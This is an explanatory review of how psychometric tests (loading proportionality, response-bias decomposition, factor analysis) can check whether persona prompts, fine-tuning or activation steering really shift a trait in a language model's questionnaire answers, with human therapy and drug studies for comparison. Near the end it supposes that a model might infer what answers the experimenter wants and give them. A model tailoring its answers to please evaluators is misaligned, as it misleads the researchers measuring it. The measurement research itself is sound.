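# Experimental interventions as tests of whether a trait causes a language model's questionnaire answers

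## What it would mean for a trait to cause a model's answers

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. If it is given a personality questionnaire, it will fill it in. Psychologists wrote such questionnaires to measure people's traits, which are lasting differences in how they tend to feel and behave. Researchers disagree about whether a language model's answers measure anything comparable. One way to test this is to try to raise or lower a single trait in the model and see which answers change.

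In the simplest experiment of this kind, a researcher gives a model an extraversion questionnaire twice, the second time after telling it that it is an outgoing person who loves company. The second score is higher. The instruction may have increased something in the model that deserves the name extraversion, which then raised the score. But if the word "outgoing" also appears in the questionnaire, the model may simply have matched the two. It may also have given the answers the instruction seemed to call for, without otherwise changing. Or the instruction may have made it more likely to agree with statements of any kind, which would raise its score on a questionnaire full of sociable statements. Any of these would produce a higher score, and several could be true at once, but a trait causes the answers only in the first case.

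### Items, traits and loadings

Each statement in a questionnaire, such as "I am the life of the party", is called an item, and the respondent typically rates it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A scale is a set of items meant to measure one trait, and its score is usually the average of the ratings. Many scales include reverse-keyed items, such as "I don't talk a lot", where agreement indicates less of the trait, so the scorer flips the rating (a 5 becomes a 1) before averaging.

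Reverse-keyed items help to detect response styles, which are habits of using the answer scale that are unrelated to an item's content. If the instruction about being outgoing only raised every answer by one point, a ten-item scale with no reverse-keyed items would show a one-point increase in average extraversion. If five of the ten items were reverse-keyed, their scores would fall by one point while the other five rose by one, so the average would not change.

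The traits that come up most in this research are the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Psychologists arrived at the set largely through factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that look for a few unobserved variables behind the correlations among many observed ones. The usual assumption about such a variable is the reflective model (a statistical model, not a language model), in which one underlying attribute produces the answers to all the items of a scale. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, write it as one equation per item:

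Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

The answer to item i, Xᵢ, equals the loading λᵢ times the trait η, plus an error εᵢ. Answers are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Nobody observes the trait directly. The loading expresses how strongly the item depends on the trait, and it is negative for a reverse-keyed item that the scorer has not flipped. The error includes everything else that affects that one answer, such as odd wording.

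If the trait also has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent of one another, the equation implies that the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings. Three items with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 should therefore correlate at 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Among respondents with exactly the same level of the trait, the items should not correlate at all, a property that psychometricians call local independence. Other common causes produce the same pattern. For example, barometer readings and storms are correlated because air pressure affects both, but at any given pressure, the reading doesn't help predict a storm.

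Some personality psychologists think that traits literally cause people's questionnaire answers. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) cites McCrae and Costa, two leading proponents of the Big Five, for the view that extraversion causes people to go to parties and so determines how they answer a question about party-going.

Two other accounts explain why items go together without assuming a common cause. On a composite or formative account, the score only summarises the items. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden give the example of socioeconomic status in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. Status summarises income, education and neighbourhood, so a raise changes a person's status rather than resulting from it. On a network account, the things the items describe directly affect one another. For example, insomnia might worsen a depressed person's feelings of worthlessness.

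### What makes a score a measurement

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, define validity causally. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other tests are not part of the definition. In their view, research on validity should instead study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores. For the model with the raised extraversion score, the definition requires that the model have some property that exists whether or not anyone gives it a questionnaire, and that this property affect the numbers it picks.

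This standard is demanding, and a rival tradition does not use it. In that tradition, as Eronen (2024) describes it in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, validity comes in degrees and belongs to a particular use of a score. On this view, intelligence tests have some validity for predicting school results because the two correlate, whatever produces the test scores. A software company that only wants to predict whether a model with a high agreeableness score will flatter its users might need only such a correlation. The prediction could succeed without showing whether any trait caused the answers.

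Eronen sets a weaker requirement than the 2004 definition, treating a causal path from the attribute to the outcome as necessary for measurement but perhaps not sufficient. Without such a path, a score could still track an attribute if the score caused the attribute, if a third factor caused both, or if the two overlapped in meaning, so that their correlation was partly a matter of definition. Eronen does not count the first and last cases as measurement and finds the second too unstable, since the score would stop tracking the attribute as soon as something other than the third factor changed the attribute. Overlap in meaning is possible for a language model whenever a researcher writes the instruction in the same words as the items.

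Eronen argues that even the weaker condition is hard to satisfy because many psychological concepts lump different things together. Patients who report "impaired concentration" may mean that their mind goes blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off topic. If these have different causes and effects, then no single thing called impaired concentration causes the answers, even though every answer responds to something real. Extraversion in a language model could similarly consist of separate tendencies, such as a chatty writing style and a readiness to claim a large circle of friends, with some questionnaire items measuring one and some the other.

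### Why a good fit is not enough

Even if a single factor accounts for many language models' answers to the extraversion items, this does not show that a trait caused them, because factor models can also fit data that no trait produced. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden describe a 1978 demonstration by Wood in which people tossed coins and the tosses were treated as test answers. The results perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard one-trait model for right-or-wrong items, but nobody thinks a coin-tossing ability caused the heads. Borsboom and colleagues also point out that the covariances used in factor analysis cannot distinguish five continuous personality factors from six discrete personality types.

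The network account raises the same problem more sharply. According to *Network Psychometrics*, a network of yes-or-no items that directly affect each other can produce exactly the same distribution of answers as a model with latent (unobserved) variables like η. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between the two.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt distinguish between basic and structural factor models. A basic model consists only of the equation above. A structural one adds two causal claims: outside influences reach the items only through the trait, and the items themselves have no effects on anything else. Suppose a randomised trial finds that a treatment raises the average score on a scale. The treatment may have raised the trait, which then raised the items, or it may have raised the items one by one without affecting any trait. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt stress that the equation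 can fit equally well either way. The researcher with the two questionnaire scores has the same problem, with an instruction to be outgoing as the treatment.

*Toward a causal interpretation of the common factor model* (2017) defends reading factor models causally. It argues that most researchers want to explain the correlations among items, not just summarise them, and that only a causal reading justifies assuming local independence or concentrating on what the items share. But this argument applies only where there is already good reason to expect a common cause. For people, a psychologist might cite genetics or the stability of behaviour over decades, but for a language model someone would first have to find such a reason.

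An experiment can distinguish between explanations when correlations cannot. Suppose a doctor treats a depressed patient's insomnia and nothing else. If the symptoms form a network in which they affect one another, the patient's feelings of worthlessness should also ease. If the symptoms are only joint effects of an underlying depression, those feelings should not change. Intervening on the trait itself, by contrast, should shift every item on the scale in proportion to its loading.

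### One respondent or many

Factor models of personality are normally fitted to data from many people who each answer once. They explain why one person scores higher than another, but Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden deny that this reveals anything about causes inside a single person. They interpret "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" as a disguised comparison between Einstein and somebody else, rather than a claim about how his mind works. Height is different because platform shoes can make one person taller, and Einstein wearing them reaches the same shelf as a taller man, whereas no one had shown an equivalent for intelligence.

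Weinberger (2015) objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within the individual. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) acknowledged that the objection shows how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are.

This dispute matters for language models because an experimenter who prompts or alters a model is changing one respondent, not comparing thousands. Loadings estimated from a human population, or from many characters that a model plays in turn, may not describe what happens when someone strengthens a trait in one model. But unlike psychologists who study people, the experimenter can repeat a question without earlier answers affecting later ones. To learn whether a person has a fixed probability of giving some answer, a psychologist would have to ask the same question many times and brainwash the person in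 between, which psychometricians have used as a thought experiment. With a language model, researchers routinely do the equivalent by clearing the text and asking again.

### What an informative intervention requires

Changing a score is easy, and most ways of doing it are uninformative about the trait. The philosopher James Woodward has worked out what separates the useful ones. On his account X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and the difficulty lies in specifying what counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four requirements. Let the intervention be the instruction, X the model's extraversion, and Y its rating of "I am the life of the party":

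1. The instruction alone must set the level of extraversion, overriding whatever set it before.
2. It must not affect the rating by any route that bypasses extraversion.
3. It must not itself result from something that affects the rating by such a route.
4. It must leave all other causes of the rating as they were, apart from any that lie on the path through extraversion.

The encyclopedia illustrates a bypass with the placebo effect. Patients who take an ineffective drug recover because being treated helps them, so taking the drug is correlated with recovery even though the drug itself does nothing. Similarly, an instruction bypasses the trait if the model picks 5 because the instruction implies that the experimenter would like a 5. The third requirement fails if the researcher consults the questionnaire while writing the instruction, because the questionnaire's wording then influences both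 the instruction and the answer. A change in response style violates the fourth requirement.

Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be both "soft" and "fat-handed". A soft intervention changes a variable without removing its usual causes, so it fails the first requirement. An instruction to be outgoing is soft because it does not remove the effects of the model's training. A soft intervention can still reveal the trait's effect if it influences the answer only through the trait.

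Fat-handed interventions, which change other causes of the outcome besides the one being studied, are a more serious problem. Eronen and Bringmann (2021) explain in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* that they are so common because psychologists have no direct way to alter a thought or feeling. Psychologists instead use verbal instructions and other outside stimuli, which are too imprecise to change one thing at a time. For example, nobody can currently make people feel a loss of control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety. Researchers also can't easily check what else they changed, because they observe mental states only through self-reports and behaviour.

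The main example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited store. In a typical experiment, people resist a plate of cookies and then attempt a hard puzzle. If they do badly, the store may have run low, but they may also be annoyed at having to resist the cookies or have stopped caring about the puzzle.

Eronen and Bringmann accept experiments that manipulate something external, such as a drug or a picture, and record its psychological effects. By the same standard, a researcher can show that a sentence about being outgoing raised a model's score. Their objection applies to the further inference that the sentence raised extraversion, which in turn raised the score.

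Part of their argument does not carry over to language models. A researcher can read and overwrite the numbers that make up a model's internal states, and can run the same model on the same text with and without a single change, which no one can do with a person. But until someone knows which numbers make up extraversion and nothing else, even a very precise edit to them may still be fat-handed, meaning that it changes other psychological traits as well.

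### Context, weights and activations

What a language model writes depends on its context and its weights. The context is the text the model is working from, including any instructions, the conversation so far and the questionnaire item. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that the model acquired in training and that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model combines the two, layer by layer, into further numbers called activations, which it uses to compute how probable each possible next piece of text is. Researchers can try to change a trait by changing the context, the weights or the activations.

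A persona prompt changes the context by adding text that tells the model to answer as someone with a given trait or description. The text can be as short as "you are extremely outgoing" or as long as a page of invented biography. Prompting takes little effort and requires no access to the model's internals, and its effect ends when the text is removed. It is also the nearest equivalent of the verbal instructions that Eronen and Bringmann distrust. The persona usually stays in the context while the model answers every item, so its wording can affect each answer directly, without acting through the trait.

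Targeted fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on examples chosen to shift one trait. For instance, training on a large set of replies in the voice of a sociable, talkative person makes similar replies more probable. The model can then take the questionnaire without an instruction in its prompt, which removes the most obvious bypass. But sociable, talkative people also tend to be cheerful and informal in writing, and nothing in the training distinguishes the trait the researcher meant to shift from these other qualities.

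Activation steering leaves both the weights and the wording alone. The researcher first looks for a trait direction, a list of numbers (a vector) along which the activations differ between high and low expressions of the trait. A common recipe is to run the model on a batch of outgoing texts and a batch of reserved ones, average the activations at some layer for each batch, and subtract one average from the other. Call the result v. While the model answers the questionnaire, the researcher replaces the activations h at that layer with

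h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards reserve. A related method, ablation, removes whatever part of the activations lies along v, and so tests whether the answers depend on that direction in the first place. With either method the word "outgoing" need never appear in the context. But v contains every average difference between the two batches, so if the outgoing texts were also the happier ones, adding v makes the model happier too.

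## The pattern across items that a single cause predicts

An edit that makes a model both happier and more outgoing can raise its extraversion score as much as an edit that changes extraversion alone, but the answers to individual items may change differently. If an edit affects the answers only through the trait, the answer to each item should change in proportion to that item's loading. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt proved a theorem to this effect and based two statistical tests on it.

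### The proportionality theorem

In the reflective model, Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, let Z be the experimental condition, with Z = 1 if the language model was instructed to be outgoing and Z = 0 otherwise. The theorem also requires that, among respondents with the same level of the trait, the answers do not depend on Z. An instruction that encouraged a language model to pick high numbers regardless of its extraversion would violate this assumption.

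To find the average answer to item i in condition z, first average over respondents who share a trait level η, then average over the levels. Within a level the condition makes no difference, by assumption, and the errors average out to zero, which leaves λᵢη. Averaging over the levels then gives

E(Xᵢ | Z = z) = λᵢ E(η | Z = z)

where E(… | Z = z) means the average in condition z. Subtracting the average without the instruction from the average with it gives the effect on item i, written Δᵢ:

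Δᵢ = λᵢ Δη

Nobody can observe Δη, the intervention's effect on the trait. But it is the same number for every item, so dividing each item's effect by its loading must always give the same result:

Δ₁/λ₁ = Δ₂/λ₂ = Δ₃/λ₃ = … = Δη

A researcher can therefore check the claim without measuring the trait. In the most extreme case, an intervention changes the answers to one item but has no effect on another item with a non-zero loading. The intervention then cannot be affecting the items only through the trait, however well the factor model fits.

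Under the theorem, the ratios must also agree when Z is a later outcome, such as whether a person dies, or a variable correlated with the trait only because a third factor affects both. The items may affect one another, provided that the equation and the assumption about Z still hold. If there are several traits, the effect on each item is the sum of its loading on each trait times the change in that trait. Data can contradict this version too if there are more items than traits, which will matter when an intervention changes traits that nobody targeted.

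### Three ways to raise a score

Suppose an extraversion scale has four items with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5. The last item is reverse-keyed, and its scores have not yet been reversed. The table shows how much three interventions would change each item's rating, in standard deviations, with the effect divided by the loading in parentheses.

| Item | Loading | Trait rises by one unit | Only the first item changes | Agreement rises |
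|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am the life of the party" | 0.8 | +0.8 (1.0) | +0.8 (1.0) | +0.4 (0.5) |
| "I start conversations" | 0.6 | +0.6 (1.0) | 0 (0) | +0.4 (0.67) |
| "I feel comfortable around people" | 0.4 | +0.4 (1.0) | 0 (0) | +0.4 (1.0) |
| "I don't talk a lot" | −0.5 | −0.5 (1.0) | 0 (0) | +0.4 (−0.8) |

The ratios agree only when the trait rises. Someone who saw only the scale score could not tell the other two interventions apart, because both raise the average by 0.2 after the fourth item is reverse-scored. A rise of about 0.35 units in the trait would have raised the average by the same amount.

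The tendency to agree is detectable mainly because of the reverse-keyed item. Without that item, the ratios would be 0.5, 0.67 and 1.0, and a small, noisy experiment might not distinguish these from equal ratios. If the three remaining items all had loadings of 0.6, their ratios would be exactly equal, and the tendency to agree would be mistaken for extraversion.

Plotting each item's effect against its loading also shows when an intervention has changed both the trait and agreement. A change in the trait alone puts the points on a straight line through the origin, with slope Δη. A rise in agreement alone puts them on a horizontal line above zero. If the trait rises by 0.5 and agreement by 0.2, the four effects are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.05, which lie on a sloping line that misses the origin. The ratios are unequal because agreement also rose, but the slope still shows that the trait rose by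 0.5. Unequal ratios therefore do not rule out a change in the trait.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) separate trait from agreement more simply, treating all items as equally sensitive to the trait. They average a respondent's forward-keyed ratings and, separately, the unflipped reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference between the two averages reflects the trait. Half their sum, measured from the midpoint of the scale, reflects what they call response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale. They used this to compare models, but the same arithmetic works for the change between two conditions. In the last column of the table, both averages rise by 0.4, so the estimated trait does not change and the estimated bias rises by 0.4.

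### Testing the ratios

In real data the ratios never match exactly, so a researcher has to decide whether they differ by more than chance would explain. One of VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's tests first estimates the loadings from the covariances between items, which requires at least three items. It then finds the set of item averages that satisfies proportionality and is closest to the observed averages. If the intervention affects the answers only through the trait, the distance between the two sets, T₀, follows a chi-square distribution with (d − 1)(p − 1) degrees of freedom, for d items and p conditions. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, and a much larger T₀ is evidence that the intervention also affects the answers in other ways.

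The test's weak point is the estimated loadings, because the estimates assume that the items' errors are independent. If two items share an odd phrase, their answers correlate for a reason unrelated to the trait. Their estimated loadings are then too high, and the test may reject a real common cause.

Their other test doesn't use the loadings and needs only two items, but it requires at least three conditions. Under a single cause, the effect on item i in condition z must have the form αᵢβ_z, one number for the item times one for the condition. The effects therefore have the same profile across items in every condition and differ only in size. If a prompt changed the four items above by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5, and fine-tuning changed them by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.25, the two profiles would match. The test statistic, T₁, has (d − 1)(p − 2) degrees of freedom.

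This test looks well suited to language models, for which trustworthy loadings are hard to find. But the conditions should differ in kind, not just in strength. Suppose a researcher compares prompts containing "slightly outgoing", "fairly outgoing" and "extremely outgoing", and the word "outgoing" directly affects the answer to each item because the item has similar wording. If a stronger adverb multiplies all these direct effects by the same factor, the profile keeps its shape, and the results pass the test even though no trait is involved. A prompt and a change to the model's weights are less likely to have direct effects in the same proportions across items.

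VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both tests to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire. Its items fit a single factor well, and its original paper has more than 34,000 citations. Kim and colleagues had earlier used the scale to study 12,998 people in the US Health and Retirement Study. Over four years, people in the top third for life satisfaction were 26% less likely to die than those in the bottom third, after adjustment for many other differences.

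When Kim and colleagues analysed the items one at a time, four had fairly similar associations with death, with risk ratios from 0.72 to 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", was practically unrelated to survival, with a risk ratio of 0.98. The test with estimated loadings, applied to the answers of 12,135 people, gave T₀ = 57.25. If there were a single cause, T₀ would be about 4, and the probability of a value as large as 57.25 would be about 1 in 90 billion. The test without loadings needs more than two groups, so VanderWeele and Vansteelandt divided 10,362 people by whether they had died and whether they had exercised at least once a week. This gave T₁ = 141.73, compared with about 8 for a single cause.

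So no single variable called life satisfaction links all five answers to mortality. The scale may still be a useful summary of how people regard their lives, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt do not conclude that it is a bad one. Without the fifth item, the other four might look like effects of one cause, but only in relation to mortality. With another outcome, or a treatment, those four might not fit a single cause either.

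### How far the items depart from a single cause

A tiny p-value does not mean a large departure. Even trivial differences between the ratios become statistically significant with enough data, and a researcher can easily collect a hundred thousand answers from a language model. It therefore helps to know how much the effects vary from item to item.

Item response theory, a family of models for answers that fall into categories, offers a way to estimate this. In the version for treatment effects, the log-odds that respondent j gives item i a higher rating are

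θⱼ + bᵢ + ζᵢTⱼ

Here θⱼ is respondent j's level of the trait, which the treatment shifts by β on average, and bᵢ reflects how readily people endorse item i. Tⱼ is 1 for treated respondents and 0 for the rest. The total effect on item i is β + ζᵢ, so ζᵢ is the part that the shift in the trait does not explain. If the treatment affects answers only through the trait and all items are equally sensitive to it, every ζᵢ is zero. The standard deviation of the ζᵢ, σ_ζ, measures how far the data depart from this pattern.

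Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, fitted such a model to 24 randomised trials of a common class of antidepressants. The trials rated 5,313 patients on the 17 items of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale after six weeks on the drug or a placebo. The average effect was −0.20, meaning that the drugs cut the odds of a more severe rating by about 18%. The standard deviation across items was 0.18, almost as large as the average effect. For a new item of the same kind, the model predicts an effect between −0.58 and +0.17, so the drugs could plausibly make some symptoms worse.

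Six of the items, including depressed mood, guilt and loss of interest in work and activities, improved more than three times as much as the other eleven (−0.38 against −0.11). This split explained half of the variance in the item effects. Gilbert and colleagues also mention side effects. The drugs can cause insomnia, stomach trouble, loss of appetite and sexual problems, even in healthy volunteers, and the scale has items on all of these. A patient whose depression lifts may therefore score worse on an insomnia item because the drug disturbs sleep directly, without acting through depression.

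However, σ_ζ measures such bypasses accurately only if the items have equal loadings. Suppose the depressed-mood item depends more on depression than the insomnia item does. A drug that acted only on depression would then change the depressed-mood item more, and the model would treat the difference as a departure from a single cause. This might partly explain the larger effects on the six items, since researchers chose them to measure the severity of depression. A fairer model multiplies θⱼ by a separate sensitivity aᵢ for each item, so that the predicted effect is aᵢβ and ζᵢ is only the departure from that prediction. Gilbert and colleagues point readers to such extensions, which take more computing.

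### Ceilings and uneven steps

Log-odds have a practical advantage over raw ratings because rating scales have limits. An item with an average of 4.8 out of 5 can rise by at most 0.2, however much the trait increases. Percentages of agreement on yes-or-no items have the same problem. Suppose two such items are equally sensitive to a trait, but a model initially agrees with one half the time and with the other 95% of the time. An intervention that adds 1 to the log-odds of both raises agreement from 50% to 73% on the first and from 95% to 98% on the second. The raw effects differ by a factor of about seven, so a test of whether they are proportional to the items' sensitivity would wrongly reject a single cause.

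Language models often score near the top of trait scales before any intervention. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that models generally scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and intellect or imagination, and that their scores varied less. Their extraversion scores overlapped most with those of people. An intervention meant to make a model more agreeable may therefore have little room to raise its score, so trying to make the model less agreeable would often be more informative.

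A related problem is that the ratings on a scale are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. Moving from 4 to 5 on "I am the life of the party" may take a larger change in extraversion than moving from 3 to 4, and the steps may differ between items. The model that Gilbert and colleagues fitted allows for unequal steps by estimating a threshold between each rating and the next. A researcher with access to a language model's output probabilities can also avoid part of the problem by recording the probability of every rating, rather than just the rating the model gives. If the answer to an item stays at 5, the probability of a 5 may still rise from 90% to 99%.

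These models make their own assumptions. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) reports simulations in which a treatment raised a latent variable by 2 on average. A related item response model estimated this effect correctly when the treatment affected everyone equally, but its estimates were substantially biased when the effect varied mildly from person to person. An instruction to be outgoing probably affects some models, or some of the characters a model plays, more than others. If raw ratings and log-odds lead to different conclusions about proportionality, the conclusion depends on the scale and deserves little confidence.

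### Whose loadings?

Each ratio has a loading in its denominator, and a loading depends on the population used to estimate it. A researcher could estimate the loadings from people, from a collection of different language models, or from one model answering under many prompts. These three sets of loadings may differ, so an intervention could pass the test with one set and fail it with another.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that causal conclusions about a single individual require a measurement model of the processes within that individual, and that loadings estimated from differences between individuals do not provide such a model.

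For example, some companies might train their models to deny having friends or going to parties, while others do not. Answers about friends and parties would then rise and fall together across models, and a factor analysis would give these items high loadings on a single factor, even if the factor mainly reflected company policy. If a researcher then made one of the models chattier, its answers about starting conversations might change a great deal while its answers about parties stayed the same. The test would fail, even if chattiness were a single cause within that model.

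VanderWeele and Vansteelandt explain that if a new treatment directly affects only two items of a scale, the correlations among the items change as more people receive it, and a one-factor model that used to fit may stop fitting. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant could be such a treatment.

Human loadings come from large samples, but they are useful only if the items relate to the trait in the same way in models as in people. Psychometricians call this metric invariance, a weak form of measurement invariance that requires equal loadings but allows the average answers and the errors to differ. *Position* (2025), a paper against using human tests on AI, reports that measurement invariance between people and language models does not hold for a personality questionnaire. It argues that either the questionnaire is flawed or personality works differently in models,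 if they have one at all. This makes the proportionality test ambiguous. When the effects of an intervention on a model don't match human loadings, the intervention may have bypassed the trait, or the loadings may be wrong for models.

### Factor analyses of model answers

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research with language models, concludes, as *Position* does, that factor models derived from people fit language models' answers poorly. In a typical case, *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) tested whether the five factors expected of a questionnaire on self-regulated learning fit the answers generated by each of five language models. The comparative fit index ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want a value above 0.90 or 0.95.

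An earlier study shows that factor analysis can fail badly on language models' answers. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three now long-outdated OpenAI models. The expected six factors fitted the human answers only moderately. For GPT-3.5 the analysis produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it did not converge. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. When Peereboom and colleagues let the data determine the factors, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. This suggests the direction of the wording shaped the answers more than the subject did.

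But factor analysis may not have been able to detect a trait in these answers, because it needs the trait's level to vary. The 400 runs of each model differed only in random sampling and in the setting that controls how random it is. If a model has one fixed level of extraversion, all 400 runs measure that same level. Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population of respondents, and they acknowledge that if a model is more like one individual, this method cannot estimate its latent structure.

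Comparing different models avoids this problem, since each counts as one respondent and they can differ in their traits. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". Among 20,993 people, the correlation between average ratings of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait. Among the models it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that rated one kind of item highly also tended to rate the opposite kind highly. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% among people. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had less of this bias than the open ones but still showed a positive correlation.

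An intervention that only made a model agree more would therefore pass the proportionality test. A one-factor analysis of those 56 models would mostly recover the bias, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would load on it in the same direction before flipping. The intervention would move every item in proportion to these loadings, and the researcher might report a successful change in neuroticism. High internal consistency would not rule out this error. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the models' answers looked highly consistent when few or no items were reverse-keyed, but that the consistency fell to about zero when half of them were.

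Different questionnaires may measure something in common besides response bias. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects ranging from personality and empathy to well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then found the weighted sum of scores that captured the most variation between models. This sum, the first principal component, accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and 32 of the 45 scores had an absolute correlation with it above 0.5.

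To find out what the component reflected, three psychology students rated several hundred items without knowing the hypothesis. Models high on the component were more likely to endorse items about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and less likely to endorse socially desirable ones. Desirability had the stronger association when the two were analyzed together. Asking the models to answer as a typical human also changed the results, as expected if the models had differed partly in how readily they claimed human experiences for themselves. But together, the six properties the students rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component.

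As Borsboom (2006) points out, a principal component is a composite of the scores, so it cannot cause them. A real tendency, such as reluctance to claim feelings, may have produced the 47.1%, but the calculation does not show that it did.

Questionnaires written for language models do somewhat better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) started from 240 items and found five factors, including responsiveness, guardedness and verbosity. The factors were nearly identical in two halves of the data, and none correlated significantly with a Big Five trait after correction for multiple comparisons. The loadings still depended on which models were in the sample, and the verbosity factor changed considerably when OpenAI's four models were left out. The expected structure also fitted poorly overall, with a comparative fit index of 0.53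 in the strictest version. The models' ranking on items that described a scenario was unrelated to their ranking on direct questions.

The remaining option is to make one model play many characters and treat each character as a respondent. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) varied the prompts to simulate different personality types and found that the answers did not separate into the five factors seen in people. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) obtained more recognisable results from simulated characters and a long list of adjectives. One factor was plainly introversion, with loadings of 0.79 for "ungregarious", 0.78 for "distant" and 0.76 for "aloof". But these words are near-synonyms, so a model that only kept its word choices consistent would also produce high loadings.

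*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model one real person's answers to every item of one questionnaire in each prompt, then had it answer six other questionnaires as that person. Repeating this for 272 people produces correlations between scales that a researcher can compare with the human correlations.

For an experiment that changes a single model, loadings from its own characters seem the most relevant, since they at least describe how that model's answers vary together. But the comparison could be circular if the characters have descriptions like "outgoing" and "reserved" and the intervention is an instruction to be outgoing. The loadings and the effects would then come from the same kind of prompt, and they would match even if the model only compared words. A stricter check would still estimate the loadings from characters but change the model in another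 way, such as by altering its activations.

### What a pass leaves open

If the test fails and the loadings are sound, at least one of the assumptions behind a single route is false. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt stress that a failed test does not show which alternative is true. The intervention may have acted directly on each item, on two traits, or on one trait and directly on one item. There may also be no trait at all.

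A pass is harder to interpret, because the experiment might have been too small to detect differences between the ratios. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt think that if the ratios agree across many treatments and outcomes, confidence in a single cause should grow, though the agreement would not prove it. For a language model, such agreement would mean that prompts, fine-tuning and changes to activations all produce the same profile of effects on scales with many reverse-keyed items.

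Even passing this test many times would not identify the cause. In the theorem, η is whatever variable has these loadings, and it need not be extraversion. A model's general tendency to describe itself favorably, or to claim human experiences, could also move a scale's items in fixed proportions. The model could also be playing a role, since its training text contains a great deal about how outgoing people describe themselves. From this it might predict a strong change on the party item and a weaker one on the item about feeling comfortable. If it inferred that the experimenter wanted an extravert's answers and gave them, the ratios could be as equal as if its extraversion had really risen.

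## Experiments that change traits and states in people

Psychologists have tried to change people's traits with therapy, drugs, phone apps and plain instructions. Their results are open to many of the same rival explanations as experiments on language models. Someone who has spent three months trying to become more outgoing may rate themselves higher afterwards because they have changed, or because they want the effort to have been worthwhile. The better experiments include comparison groups that help to distinguish these explanations. A few also check whether the answer to each question changed in proportion to the question's loading on the trait.

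### Therapy, drugs and mood

Brent Roberts and colleagues gathered 207 studies for *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017). Most tested clinical treatments and included a personality questionnaire alongside their main measures. Trait scores changed by 0.37 standard deviations (d = 0.37) over an average of 24 weeks. The changes were similar in the true experiments and persisted in later follow-ups. In his own summary, Roberts reports that neuroticism improved, openness did not change, and the other three traits changed a little.

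It is less clear what these scores reflect. Roberts and colleagues found that the type of therapy made little difference. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) report in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* that most of the change came early and levelled off after eight to ten weeks. Both findings would make sense if the patients had simply started to feel better. Depressed people may describe their whole character negatively, so their neuroticism scores could fall because their mood has improved. Researchers call this the state effect hypothesis.

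In *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), Tang and colleagues tested whether a better mood is enough to lower neuroticism scores. They randomly assigned adults with moderate to severe depression to the antidepressant paroxetine (120 patients), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60). The placebo patients' depression ratings improved by 1.2 standard deviations, so their neuroticism scores should have fallen substantially if a better mood were enough. They fell by only 0.18 standard deviations, and extraversion scores rose by 0.08. Neither change was statistically significant. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally, and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion.

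This is good evidence that mood alone did not produce the drug's effect on the questionnaire. But matching patients on improvement loses some of the benefit of randomisation. Only the treatment was randomised, so placebo patients who improved as much as the drug patients may have differed from them in other ways. By contrast, cognitive therapy's advantage over the placebo on neuroticism was no longer significant once Tang and colleagues controlled for depression, so a better mood may have been enough to produce it.

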